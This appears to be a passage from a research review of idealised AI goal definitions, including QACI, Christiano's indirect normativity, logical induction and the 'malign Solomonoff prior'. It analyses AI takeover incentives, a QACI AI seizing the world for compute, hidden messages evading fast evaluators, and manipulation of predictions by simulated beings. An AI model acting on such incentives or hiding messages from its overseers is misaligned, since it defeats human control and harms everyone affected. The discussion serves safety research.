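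*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops joint prediction into a new ideal definition. The agent's hypotheses are "universes", each describing the agent and its surroundings together, including any other agents. The agent has a single prior over universes that favours simple ones, and it picks the action with the best expected outcome when that action is treated as evidence about which universe it is in. For A in its box, sending a 1 is evidence that the computer sends a 1 and the lamp comes on. A no longer has to choose between a model in which it controls the wire from outside and one in which its outputs don't matter. Seeing its own hardware can then improve its predictions without removing its reason to act.

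The central theorem states that the agent's predictions converge to the truth if its prior gives some weight to the true universe. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on the prior. The paper meets it with reflective oracles and also with a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself. The paper proves that such a predictor exists and that its hypotheses can cover all computable universes.

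As with Leike's Bayesian agents, this guarantee doesn't cover actions that the agent never takes. For example, A could become nearly certain that it will send a 0 and still be wrong about what would happen if it sent a 1, so part of Christiano's problem could return. The paper's main result about several agents has a similar limit. Their behaviour approaches a state in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong about actions that nobody takes. Stronger conclusions need additional conditions.

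Even with unlimited computing power, the new ideal can also lead to different actions from AIXI's. Under a Solomonoff prior, a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same code can describe both. The paper proves that an agent with such a prior always treats its own behaviour as some evidence about its environment.

The effect is clearest in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same agent. Suppose each gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its twin's choice as independent of its own will defect, because defecting gives a higher reward whatever the twin does. An agent of the new kind that is sure its twin will choose as it does compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Replacing AIXI with this ideal therefore changes both how the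 agent models its computer and what counts as acting well.

A version of AIXI that runs on a physical computer still has to approximate, because no computable predictor can learn every computable universe. In the twins' prisoner's dilemma, if the agent gives probability p to its twin making the same choice, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3p and defecting has one of 5 − 4p. The agent therefore cooperates when p is above 5/7, about 0.714. An approximation that estimated p as 0.70 when the ideal value was 0.75 would defect where the ideal agent would cooperate.

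## Goals defined through a universal prior: Christiano's proposal and QACI

The goal in the letters example depends on what a universal prior implies about a person's answers. Two detailed proposals, Christiano's and QACI, take this form. In both, the optimiser searches for an action that would rate highly after the person had thought for a long time. The universal prior, which is incomputable, therefore helps define the agent's goal as well as its predictions.

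### Christiano's formalisation

An early detailed proposal of this kind came from Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way of finding the right values instead of the values themselves. Christiano's version has three steps:

1. Record a large amount of data about a person, and use a simplicity prior to pick out a model that reproduces the data.
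2. Place this model in a hypothetical setting where it has vast computing power and plenty of time to think.
3. Take whatever the model finally writes down as the definition of a utility function, U.

Nobody has to run the model, because the recorded data, the prior and the description of the setting together determine U. A wrong model does more damage here than in the letters example, where program Q gave one bad answer. If a limit on running time made Q win in step 1, Q would be the model used for the reflection, and its output would determine all of U. Centuries of extra time would not help, because Q applies a rule of thumb and does not deliberate.

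Christiano claimed only that, as far as he knew, his proposal was the first precise goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" when pursued without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate way to control an AI. The proposal was appealing because it left the unsolved philosophical questions to someone with more time to answer them.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) objects that the technical choices settle some of those questions in advance. Hunger makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but the ability to suffer hunger may also help make people care about others. The designer must also decide how long the model reflects, and people have much weaker intuitions about that than about right and wrong. If the objection is correct, the fault is in the ideal definition, so even an agent that computed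 U exactly would inherit it.

### Acting on a utility that nobody has computed

The same essay compares U to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to define but infeasible to compute. The prime number theorem implies that about one in every $8.8\times10^{29}$ numbers below this bound is prime, which gives the count to within about one part in $10^{30}$. But nobody knows how to tell whether the count is odd or even with more than 50 percent confidence. An agent could therefore act well today if its goal depended on the size of the count, but it would have to guess if its goal depended on the parity.

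Christiano expects a limited agent to treat U in the same way, by maximising its expected value given the agent's current beliefs about it. He develops the idea in *Indirect decision theory*, an Arbital essay on a related definition. That definition rates actions directly, by how good the person would judge each one after idealised reflection. An AI uncertain about that judgement should act sensibly given its uncertainty, as a person would.

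Rating actions also reduces what the reflection has to achieve. The reflection only needs to be as wise as the AI, because a hidden benefit that the AI cannot anticipate could not influence its choice. Christiano thinks this is a much weaker requirement than people would set for a process they entrusted with the entire future.

Some verdicts are easy to predict, like the size of the count. Under almost any model that fits a decent person's record, that person would reject a plan to kill everyone for raw materials, so the agent can avoid such plans without simulating anybody. Other verdicts, such as how to weigh the interests of future people, may depend on details of the reflection and be harder to predict, more like the count's parity. The proposal works best if the agent can postpone those decisions. It offers little protection when a choice is urgent and irreversible and the verdict is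 hard to predict.

### Finding a person inside a simulated universe

QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval", replaces the model of a person with a pointer to one. Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson, of the research group Orthogonal, formalised it in 2023. To prepare, someone in the real world generates a very large random file on a computer and opens it. If the file contained a question instead, this person would spend about a week writing an answer and would store it with a special signature. Since the file is actually random, the person doesn't have to answer anything.

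The formula concerns what would have happened if the file had contained a question. Leake and Persson build it in stages:

1. Consider every universe that a universal quantum Turing machine can compute, with more weight on those that have simple starting conditions.
2. Find the file in a universe at some moment. This takes two programs, one that separates the file from everything else and one that puts the world back together with a different file in its place. Two other large files, created before and after the question file, help to identify the right universe. They might contain a copy of Wikipedia and a full explanation of the plan.
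3. Replace the random data with a request for a good scoring of actions, and run the altered universe forward.
4. Find a signed answer and interpret it as a mathematical expression that gives each action a score.
5. Average the scores over all the ways of carrying out the earlier stages.

In simplified form, the score of an action a is

$$S(a)=\sum_{h}w(h)\sum_{s}A_h(s)\,s(a)$$

Here h is a hypothesis about which universe is ours and where the files are, and w(h) is its weight. $A_h(s)$ is the share of the answers under h that give the scoring function s. These shares add up to one whenever the search finds any valid answer, so a hypothesis doesn't lose weight when its answers are hard to find. In a dialogue explaining the formula, Leake expects some weight to fall on meaningless data that happen to look like an answer. Such errors should mostly average out, unlike those an adversary arranges.

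A week is too short to work out a good scoring for every possible action, so the person can answer with an expression that contains another question for a copy of themselves, who has another week to work on it. A thousand weeks in a row would make about 19 years of work. The person can also send the same problem to several copies at once, so that the work continues if one of them has an accident.

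The AI receives the formula for S, returns a single action (such as a command for a computer to execute), and stops. Leake expects this action to build and launch a better AI. The most important decision, what the second AI will aim at, would then depend on the first AI's estimate of S.

### Computing costs inside the definition

Unlike M, QACI's formula penalizes running time in several places. It divides the weight of each pair of programs that find and replace a file by the time they take, much as the speed prior $S_{Kt}$ does, so a fast pair can outweigh a shorter, slower one. If the fast pair saves time by rebuilding the person's surroundings inaccurately, the formula mostly uses answers from someone in the wrong circumstances. Leake and Persson also give more weight to pairs whose altered world shares most of its past with the original, and this might outweigh the advantage in speed.

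The formula also gives later moments less weight, in proportion to $1/n^2$ for step n. For a world at step $10^{100}$, this reduces the weight by as much as adding about 664 bits to the program would. If the weight halved at each step instead, the reduction would be equivalent to adding $10^{100}$ bits, and Leake argues that a world with so little weight might as well not exist.

The formula penalises the time between question and answer in the same way. Other things equal, a signed answer found after one day gets 49 times as much weight as one found after a week. For each way of finding an answer, the formula also keeps only the earliest match. Leake wants the person's own answer to count for more than anything an AI might write into the world later, but the rule also favours a hasty answer over a considered one if both are signed.

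The design of the signature depends on the optimiser's own limits. Leake and Persson require that computing it by any method take more resources than the AI has, but no more than people working outside the AI have. Their example is a signature that requires a quantum computer, with the AI confined to ordinary ones. Computing it must also take longer than the time available to the correct search programs. Otherwise, a program could construct a signed answer from unrelated data instead of finding one that a person wrote.

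These features all belong to the ideal definition, so none of them is an artefact in the sense used so far. But they make the definition's suitability depend on facts about computation that the designer may get wrong. If somebody discovers a fast way to compute the signature, the formula for S and its value stay the same, but the designer learns that S never had the value that made it seem a safe goal. A more capable AI could therefore approximate S more closely and at the same time reveal that S was a bad choice.

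Despite its many time penalties, S is not computable, at least as Leake and Persson define it, because the formula refers to all programs that halt on every input. Deciding whether a program belongs to that set is a $\Pi_2$ problem, beyond even limit computation. An implementation could replace the condition with a fixed time limit, but its designers would then have to show that the replacement leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

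### What counts as a guess

Leake and Persson describe the AI as a program that makes a "high-expected-score guess". An expected score requires probabilities, and Leake places these in the AI and keeps them out of the formula, which describes only mathematical truth. Writing B for the AI's beliefs, the instruction is

$$\text{choose}\quad \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_B[S(a)]$$

The designer has specified S but left B open. Leake defends this by arguing that people already make reasonable guesses of this sort. One can define a man's present thoughts by simulating the universe from its beginning until it contains him. Nobody can run that simulation, but anyone who knows him can guess whether he is thinking about his father or the pope's uncle. An AI could use similar knowledge, or ask people for help.

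Leake also treats choosing the formula and building an AI that can estimate it as separate problems, and solves each by assuming the other is solved. This helps to organise the work. But nobody can check the AI's estimate of S, whereas its guesses about a person's thoughts can be tested by asking that person. A commenter on the dialogue adds that such an AI might have to be strongly superintelligent before it worked at all, which would leave no weaker stage at which to find mistakes.

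Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of one, so an agent that followed it perfectly would already know S. The theory therefore doesn't specify what B should be. Two theories published in 2016 describe good beliefs for an agent that can't follow standard probability theory perfectly.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced *logical induction*, an algorithm that assigns a price between 0 and 1 to every mathematical sentence and updates the prices daily. A share in a sentence pays 1 if someone proves it and 0 if someone refutes it. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader whose strategy is computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

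This condition implies that each price converges, and that the price of a provable sentence converges to 1. If a fast program can list an endless series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem at step n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs take far longer to find. If one tenth of the sentences in a series are true, in a pattern that no fast method can predict, the corresponding prices approach 0.1. That would be a sensible price for the claim that some very distant digit of π is a 7.

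However, the condition allows any finite number of bad prices, because a trader can make only a limited profit from them. An algorithm that satisfies it would still do so if someone overwrote its prices for the first million days. The condition therefore doesn't protect an agent that must decide on day 1,000 whether S favours keeping the letters, since the price that day could be 0.01 or 0.99. A proof may eventually correct the price, but the letters may be gone by then.

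Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *optimal polynomial-time estimators* start from a distribution of questions. Let f(x) be the true answer to question x, and let $D_k$ be a distribution over questions of difficulty k. An estimator P is optimal if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_k}\left[(P(x)-f(x))^2\right]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_k}\left[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\right]+\varepsilon(k)$$

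where ε(k) shrinks towards zero as k grows. The estimator may still be inaccurate, but no fast method is noticeably better on average. Kosoy and Appel can construct such an estimator when a fast program can generate random questions along with their answers, or with unbiased estimates of the answers. In other cases, the estimator may need extra information, called advice, that is as expensive to obtain as the answers themselves.

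This approach also fails when the designer needs the answer to a single question. If the distribution contains only that question, the best estimator is a short program with the right answer written into it. The program runs quickly, but nobody can identify it without knowing the answer. If the designer adds many similar questions, a wrong answer to the original barely affects the average error, as with the neural networks.

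The agent could practise on cases in which a person reflects for an hour, a day or a week and then reports a verdict. Under either theory, it could earn reward for learning the pattern in these cases. But both theories guarantee good estimates only in the long run or on average, and only within a series like the one that supplied the answers. If views tend to reverse after a decade of reflection, those guarantees would not cover reflection over many years, because no practice case lasted that long.

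### Two agents with the same formula

Agents with different beliefs can act differently even when they follow the same formula. Suppose that the woman's scoring function, after her reflection, will favour either privacy or openness. The agents can burn her letters, give them to a public archive, or put them in sealed storage. Suppose also that agent G assigns an 80 percent probability to her favouring privacy, and agent H assigns 40 percent.

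| Action | Score if she favours privacy | Score if she favours openness | Expected score for G | Expected score for H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burn | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Archive | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Sealed storage | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

G burns the letters and H stores them. They still share an aim, because they disagree about a fact. If both saw a proof that her reflection ends in favour of openness, both would choose the archive, and G would consider an earlier decision to burn the letters a mistake.

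A third agent, Z, maximises a surrogate. Its designer ran a calculation that took little computation and gave privacy a weight of 0.8, then defined the score of burning the letters as that number. Z also burns them, but a proof about the woman's reflection wouldn't change its choice. G therefore has the same aim as H, which behaves differently, and a different aim from Z, which behaves as G does.

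Knowing the verdict would guarantee a score of 1, so to learn it before acting, G would give up as much as 0.2 of expected score, H as much as 0.3, and Z nothing. G and H's interest in the true answer is also dangerous. Leake says that the AI, if it could, would take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power for its problem. QACI must therefore confine the AI strongly enough that it can affect the world only through the action it returns. A surrogate that is quick to compute doesn't create this particular incentive to get more computing power.

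G and Z can differ even if nobody ever learns the verdict, because in practice partial evidence can arrive without it, such as a theorem about the formula or the result of a shorter reflection. Whether an agent aims at S depends on whether such evidence changes its estimate in a reasonable way. If G's estimate stayed at 0.8 whatever it calculated, there would be no real difference between G and Z, and saying that G aims at S would add nothing to a description of its behaviour. Giving an agent the formula doesn't ensure that it will revise its estimate reasonably.

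### The dispute over approximate predictions

Kosoy raised a related worry in an online discussion with Christiano in 2016. It may be infeasible to predict a very long deliberation exactly, and it is hard to say when an approximate prediction is valid without first specifying the goal in some other way. For example, a prediction could match most of the words in the person's final answer but miss a "not". Deciding which errors matter seems to require knowing what the person values.

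Christiano replied that the agent should maximise U(a) given its uncertainty about U, rather than try to predict the deliberation. He thought this captured the appropriate notion of approximation. The reply answers part of the worry, because errors matter in proportion to their effect on the expected utility of the available actions, so nobody needs a separate measure of how close two written answers are. But it assumes that the agent's uncertainty is reasonable, which neither theory of logical uncertainty can guarantee for a single unanswered question.

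Kosoy then argued that only some utility functions are feasible goals. The simulation in Christiano's proposal requires so much computation that the agent can never run it, and it has no known structure that would make it easier to estimate than an arbitrary computation of that length. She suspected that no efficient agent can pursue arbitrary goals of this kind. Christiano agreed that an optimal predictor was almost certainly unattainable and that no known technique could build such an agent. But he pointed out that people can devote themselves to abstract goals and still compete effectively for resources and survival.

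Kosoy answered that people do this only for special goals. Mathematicians develop their intuitions on statements that someone has proved or refuted, so those intuitions are reliable mainly for statements with short proofs. A program trained on randomly generated proofs would have the same limitation. The outcome of a long reflection probably has no short proof.

Christiano accepted that premise but thought a person could still try to maximise the outcome "to the best of their abilities", and that this would be good enough. Near-optimal performance matters mainly for intermediate tasks such as gathering resources, which do provide feedback. That may be enough to make an agent effective, but it gives less reason to expect good choices at the end, when the agent has to use the resources for something the person would endorse.

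Christiano himself described a further problem, that a good predictor of U is not enough to train an agent that maximises U. Suppose that U is low whenever an output contains a hidden message, and that no fast test can distinguish such messages from random noise. The best fast predictor then gives an output the same rating with or without a message. An agent trained on these ratings could therefore put a message in every output without being penalised, even though this would predictably make U low.

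Optimisation can also select rare errors. Suppose an estimator is right about all but one in a million actions, and gives the rest a score of 1 when their true score is 0. If no ordinary action scores above 0.9, an agent that searches a billion actions will find about 1,000 with an estimate of 1, all of them worthless, even though the estimator's average squared error is only one in a million. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes a similar objection to the reflection itself. If the model settles on a utility function that is only close to the right one, maximising it may lead to very different results. An agent could allow for such errors by distrusting estimates that look too good, but it would have to know roughly how often the errors occur.

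Kosoy preferred to infer a utility function directly from a person's behaviour. A designer could train the inference method on simulated agents whose utility functions the designer had chosen and therefore knew. Christiano doubted that this would work, because the simulated agents would have to be as sophisticated as people acting in the real world, and he expected powerful AI to arrive before anyone could simulate such agents. He was also sceptical of his own earlier approach, and thought abstractly defined goals should be at best a fallback if methods with more direct feedback failed.

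### Whether a utility function has to be computable

An agent that only uses expected values might not need a computable utility function. Abram Demski argued this in 2020 with the example of a button worth 1 if someone ever presses it and 0 otherwise. A computable utility function must be continuous, so a long enough history nearly determines its value. The button's utility isn't continuous, because both values remain possible however many rounds pass without a press.

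The expected utility can still be easy to compute. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that nobody ever presses the button, and a chance of $0.8\times2^{-n}$ that the first press comes in round n. The expected utility is 0.8 at the start, falls to 0.5 after two rounds without a press, and falls to about 0.004 after ten.

Demski therefore proposed working with expected values directly. He favoured the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, in which each proposition has a probability and a desirability, which corresponds to expected utility given that the proposition is true. The agent doesn't need a function that assigns a value to every complete history of the world. Demski hoped that logical induction could supply the probabilities and desirabilities.

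Kosoy objected that expected values are often uncomputable too. Suppose coin flips select a program at the start, and someone presses the button in round n if and only if the program halts after n steps. This world is easy to simulate for any number of rounds. But the probability that someone ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. She also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. She thought Demski still had to specify the language of the propositions and how the agent should revise their desirability, and then prove that the resulting agent behaves well.

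Her counterexample shows that Demski's framework doesn't make every uncomputable utility manageable, but it doesn't show that an agent can't have one as its aim. In the random-program world, the agent could run many programs, add up the weight of those that halt, and estimate the chance that the others will. It might reasonably pay 0.3 for a ticket that pays 1 if anyone ever presses the button, and it would have reason to revise that price as more programs halted.

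The same applies to U and S. The agent may be no more able to compute their exact expected values than the functions themselves, so it has to act on estimates of the expectations too. Making the utility function computable would not help if the calculation still took longer than the agent had. For now, the agent would have to guess the result of either a million-year simulation or an incomputable sum, although only the simulation would eventually finish and show whether the guess was right.

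## Hypotheses that contain reasoners: whether a bounded prior inherits them

In the letters example, we have assumed so far that the ideal definition gets the woman's answer right. On that assumption, P, the program that simulates her deliberation, has the most weight, and approximations go wrong by missing it. But M gives weight to every program, and a program shorter than P might reproduce her record for reasons that have little to do with her.

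Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, raised this problem for definitions that identify a person by the simplest program for her behaviour. That program might describe an entire universe and reveal nothing specific to her, or someone with far more computing power might be simulating the test she takes and controlling its result. Christiano developed the second possibility in a 2016 blog post, and Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains it at length. If the argument is correct, the ideal definition itself is flawed, and a good enough approximation will have the same flaw.

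### How people inside a program could influence M

Xu's example is a program that predicts what a person will type next. It could simulate the person and her surroundings, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. Simulating the universe may take the shortest program of the three, because the universe's starting conditions may take fewer bits to describe than the state of the Earth, and M does not penalize running time. Another program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and copy out what the person types. If their universe has simpler laws, this program might be the shortest of all, and the inhabitants could alter the copy whenever they liked.

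The full argument needs several premises:

1. Some short programs simulate worlds in which intelligent beings evolve and gain control of their surroundings.
2. Some of these beings discover that a short program describes their world, so that what happens there affects M.
3. They work out which parts of their world a short program might read out as its output, and they take control of those parts.
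4. They learn that people elsewhere use M to make important decisions, and they can reproduce the data those people already have.
5. They consider influence over those decisions worth the effort.
6. They write out the correct data, which keeps their program in the running, followed by an answer that suits them.
7. The programs that read out this answer outweigh the program that the user of M had in mind.

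Mathematics guarantees only that M gives such programs some weight if they exist. The rest is conjecture about beings whom nobody has observed.

Xu illustrates the third premise with our own world. M contains a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. People could choose what this program prints by moving iron. The program is too complicated to have much weight, but beings who studied the matter could look for places to write that a simpler program would read.

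Xu argues that a dishonest program doesn't need an extra instruction to start lying at the right moment, so an honest program isn't necessarily shorter. The dishonest program contains only the laws of a world and a rule for reading it, and the lie results from what the world's inhabitants decide to do.

### The saving in description length

The beings' program has to be shorter than the honest one, or at least not much longer. A rough accounting of the bits looks like this:

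$$L_{\text{world}}+L_{\text{channel}}+L_{\text{effort}}+L_{\text{target}}\;<\;L_{\text{physics}}+L_{\text{locate}}$$

The right side is the length of a program that simulates our physics and then locates the woman's record in it. On the left, the beings' program describes their world and the channel the program reads. $L_{\text{effort}}$ reflects that beings in only some such worlds would try this. If those in one world out of 128 do, it adds 7 bits. $L_{\text{target}}$ arises because the beings must divide their effort among all the decisions they would like to influence, so a trillion equally attractive targets would add about 40 bits.

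Suppose each world takes 200 bits to describe and the channel takes 100. The left side comes to 347 bits. If locating the record takes 300 bits, the honest program needs 500, and the beings win by a factor of $2^{153}$. If locating it takes 120 bits, the honest program needs only 320 and wins by a factor of $2^{27}$. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

The argument relies on $L_{\text{locate}}$ being large. A program must use bits to point to a record at an arbitrary place in the universe. The beings don't have to point to it in the same way, because they can search simulated worlds for people about to make an important decision. Xu guesses that somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours a given world of such beings, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Beings who ignored all other cases could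 then put $10^9$ to $10^{12}$ times as much weight on each case they cared about, which saves them 30 to 40 bits.

Xu also estimates that a suitable world takes only 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify. Xu starts from the Game of Life, a simple cellular automaton, and allows about 4 bytes for the rules, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for reading out a cell. The 8 bytes are a guess. Someone making an important decision with the prior might have a million bytes of data, which leaves plenty of room for the beings' program. This doesn't show that they win, because the honest program for that data may be much shorter than a million bytes, and the argument has to compare that program with the beings' program.

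Critics have questioned other terms in the sum. The beings in a simulated world can't observe which of its features the program prints, so they have to guess. Christiano answers that they can write to many likely channels at once, whereas a camera or a hard drive ends up on a channel only by accident. A short program could also state the restriction to important decisions directly and get the same saving without containing anyone who wants to deceive. Christiano and one critic compared rough estimates and disagreed about whether this program or the one containing the beings would be shorter.

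The beings' efforts might also cancel out, since beings in different worlds would want different answers. Xu replies that the simplest world may dominate because weight falls exponentially with program length. Alternatively, the beings in each of a hundred equally simple worlds could make the attempt with a probability of 1 percent, so that on average only one attempt would occur.

### Where the loss bound gives no protection

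M's total loss is bounded, so beings who kept giving false answers would soon lose their weight. A review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* concludes that enough data must remove the problem in any computable world. It adds that this guarantee fails if the world contains the ideal predictor or reacts to its predictions, as an agent's world does.

A reply in the same discussion points out that the beings can be honest until they reach a question whose answer never appears in the data. The loss bound doesn't cover their answer to that question. This is normal for a goal defined through M, because the definition is meant to answer questions the woman never faced. Xu mentions such a case, in which a desperate humanity uses the prior to construct a utility function for the entire future, and the beings would have more reason to interfere with that decision than with almost any other.

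### Beings who cannot compute the prior

A critic objected in 2024 that the argument never explains how the beings could know enough about M. They live inside a program, so they can't compute M or simulate anyone who does. At most, they can simulate worlds in which people use some computable approximation. But the argument was supposed to be about influence over M, which is not the same as influence over the approximation.

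Suppose the approximation does run the beings' own program. Their simulation of its user then contains a copy of their world, which contains another simulation, and so on, with each level running more slowly than the one above. If the copy runs a thousand times slower than the original, then after a million years of their own history the beings will have seen only the copy's first thousand years. By the time their simulation shows the user reading their output, that moment is far in their past and they can no longer change what they wrote.

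A procedure that people rely on also has to return an answer in time, so it will probably favour fast programs, as a speed prior does. It would give almost no weight to a program that simulates a universe for billions of years before anyone in it starts sending messages. The critic concludes that beings in such simulations can influence M but can't predict it well enough to benefit, and that they can predict a practical approximation but can't influence it.

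Defenders often treat the beings' approximation of M as nearly perfect and expect the remaining error to matter little. The critic doubts this, because each level of simulation may contain a coarser approximation than the last. In some physical problems, setting a small quantity to zero changes the answer completely. Air with even a slight viscosity forms a thin layer around a wing that is crucial to how the wing flies, and a model without viscosity omits this layer. Nobody has shown whether the errors in nested approximations of M stay small or build up enough to change the result.

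The main reply is that one can often know what an algorithm favours without running it, even if running it would take a lot of computation. An expert competing with nine others to advise a government can guess which signs of competence the officials look for without having a copy of the government. Chess programs make good moves even if they treat both players' moves far ahead as random. AIXItl also relies on this kind of shortcut when a short proof establishes what a slow program would print. The beings might likewise estimate which kinds of worlds are common and what their inhabitants want without simulating any world in detail.

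This reply shows that the beings would not have to run M, but the argument needs two things that a good guess about the typical user of M can't provide. Their program must reproduce the woman's record exactly, because one wrong symbol eliminates the program. They must also know which answer serves their purposes, which requires predicting what an agent in her world would do with it.

A more formal reply uses reflective oracles and the reflective universal inductor, which show that an ideal predictor can include programs that consult it, so self-reference doesn't make the story contradictory. Whether the beings could send a message through such a predictor is less clear. If they always did the opposite of what it predicted, the only consistent prediction for a yes-or-no choice would be fifty-fifty. If they always followed it, many predictions would be consistent, and the theory wouldn't determine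 which one the predictor made. A defender answers that the predictor could still convey a lot of information, since narrowing $2^{100}$ possible actions to two supplies 99 bits. Neither side has produced a mathematical model of the whole situation.

For a goal defined through M, the objection is weaker. The beings' program counts towards the value of M whether or not anyone runs it. To reproduce the woman's record, they have to simulate her world, which they can do without M if that world is computable. But they gain nothing unless the agent's estimate of M responds to what they do. An agent that looked only at fast programs would never respond, so beings who understood this would have no reason to interfere, even with the ideal.

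Xu describes a related way the problem might disappear. If people refuse to rely on the prior because they fear manipulation, beings elsewhere may refuse for the same reason, and then nobody has a decision worth manipulating. This argument fails if some world has so much computing power that its inhabitants start using a close approximation of the prior before they notice the danger.

### What a time limit removes

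We can add a third program, R, to the letters example. R is 14 bits long and simulates a world of scheming beings for $10^{15}$ steps. These beings reproduce the woman's record and then answer "no", because burning the letters serves some purpose of theirs. We assume that P models her accurately, so she would really say "yes". As before, only the differences in length matter.

| Steps allowed per program | Finished | Computed chance of "yes" | Best action |
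|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ to just under $10^9$ | Q | 0 | burn |
| $10^9$ to just under $10^{15}$ | P and Q | 0.985 | keep |
| $10^{15}$ or more | P, Q and R | 0.015 | burn |

With a limit in the middle range, the agent does what she would have wanted. A lower limit excludes both R and the accurate model, so the agent follows the rule of thumb Q. A higher limit admits R, which has 64 times the weight of P.

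A speed prior doesn't select the middle range by itself. R is six bits shorter than P but a million times slower, and P is likewise six bits shorter than Q but a million times slower. Under the speed prior $S_{Kt}$, P therefore beats R by 15,625 to 1 and loses to Q by the same odds, so the penalty on running time suppresses the accurate model as strongly as it suppresses the manipulators.

Manipulators can also be fast. Suppose another world of beings has a 17-bit program that needs only $10^8$ steps to reproduce the record and answer "no". With a limit of $10^9$ steps, it outweighs P by 8 to 1 and the agent burns the letters, so no time limit below $10^{15}$ gives the right answer. Xu accepts that penalising time might reduce such worlds' influence but warns that one with very fast inhabitants could still dominate.

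Xu also reports an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that fast programs can contain slow reasoning. Suppose a program solves a task by searching for a neural network and then running it. Finding any network that works takes 1,000 steps, and running it takes 500. Finding an efficient network takes 5,000 steps, and running it takes 10. A penalty on total time favours the program that finds any working network, although that network runs for 490 more steps than the efficient one. It could use those extra steps to pursue a goal of its own. The argument shows only that a time penalty allows this, not that networks found this way would do it.

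Limiting which programs an agent can run may not solve the problem if the agent can still reason about programs it can't run. In another review under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy argues that the problem threatens any agent that prefers simple explanations, uses hypotheses that directly describe what it observes, and is capable enough to estimate which worlds exist and what their inhabitants want. Such an agent might conclude that it is probably in a simulation and try to please the simulators. Kosoy's argument is informal, and she says a formal analysis would have to deal with hypotheses too complex for the agent to simulate.

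One reply to Kosoy is that the problem is unlikely to matter much in realistic systems. A predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself wastes computing power, because it could have used that hypothesis's methods directly, and designers have reason to prevent such waste anyway. Kosoy answers that the predictor needn't run the smarter beings, since it can infer roughly what they would do. The response is that this is less wasteful, but an agent should still learn about the world directly when it can.

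Small models avoid the problem more simply. The suffix trees in MC-AIXI-CTW are too small to contain a reasoner, so they also can't represent the woman's deliberation.

### When a worse approximation serves the author better

If R really has most of the weight, then under M "what she would answer" is "no", and an agent that burns the letters follows its definition correctly. Whoever wrote the definition wanted something else and used M only to express it, so a closer approximation of M can take the agent further from what they meant.

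This reverses one of the earlier comparisons. An agent that aims at the ideal and treats each computation as evidence looked better than one that maximises a surrogate, because it could discover P before P finished. But it could discover R in the same way, and a proof about R's output would lead it to burn the letters. An agent that only counted programs finishing within $10^9$ steps would ignore the proof and keep the letters.

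The counting agent's advantage is no reason to prefer crude approximations in general. A designer who sees the agent keep the letters can't tell whether its limit lies in the useful range or whether keeping them is a mistake. To check, the designer would need the woman's answer, which the definition was supposed to supply. Relying on the agent being unable to run R is also fragile, as Christiano said of the similar position in the case of the agent in its box, because better hardware or a clever proof could remove the protection.

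A time limit needs an independent reason. One possible reason is that a person's brain does only so much computation while she considers a question, so a program that takes vastly longer is probably modelling something other than her decision. The designer could then make the limit part of the definition, and it would no longer be an artefact. But an accurate program may be slow only because it simulates the universe from its beginning to reach her. The limit would exclude that program along with R, and the definition would depend on a faster accurate model that might take many more bits to describe.

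Another option is to act only when the leading hypotheses agree. With R included, P still has about 1.5 percent of the weight. An agent that asked for guidance whenever a hypothesis with more than 1 percent of the weight disagreed would leave the letters alone and ask the woman. If P were 30 bits longer than R, it would have less than a billionth of the weight, and the agent would burn the letters without asking. A threshold low enough to include P would then make the agent stop over almost everything, because nearly any action conflicts with some program of that weight.

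Kosoy hopes to reduce the gap in length by changing the form of the hypotheses. If they described the physical world without specifying which part of it the agent observes, the honest program would no longer need to include $L_{\text{locate}}$, and the program containing the beings would lose its largest advantage in length. Xu considers choosing the universal machine at random from precise historical data, so that the beings couldn't tell in advance which version of the prior to target. This would work only if simulating history takes a lot of computation and beings in different worlds can't coordinate. Both remedies change the ideal definition, so approximations would have a better definition to follow.
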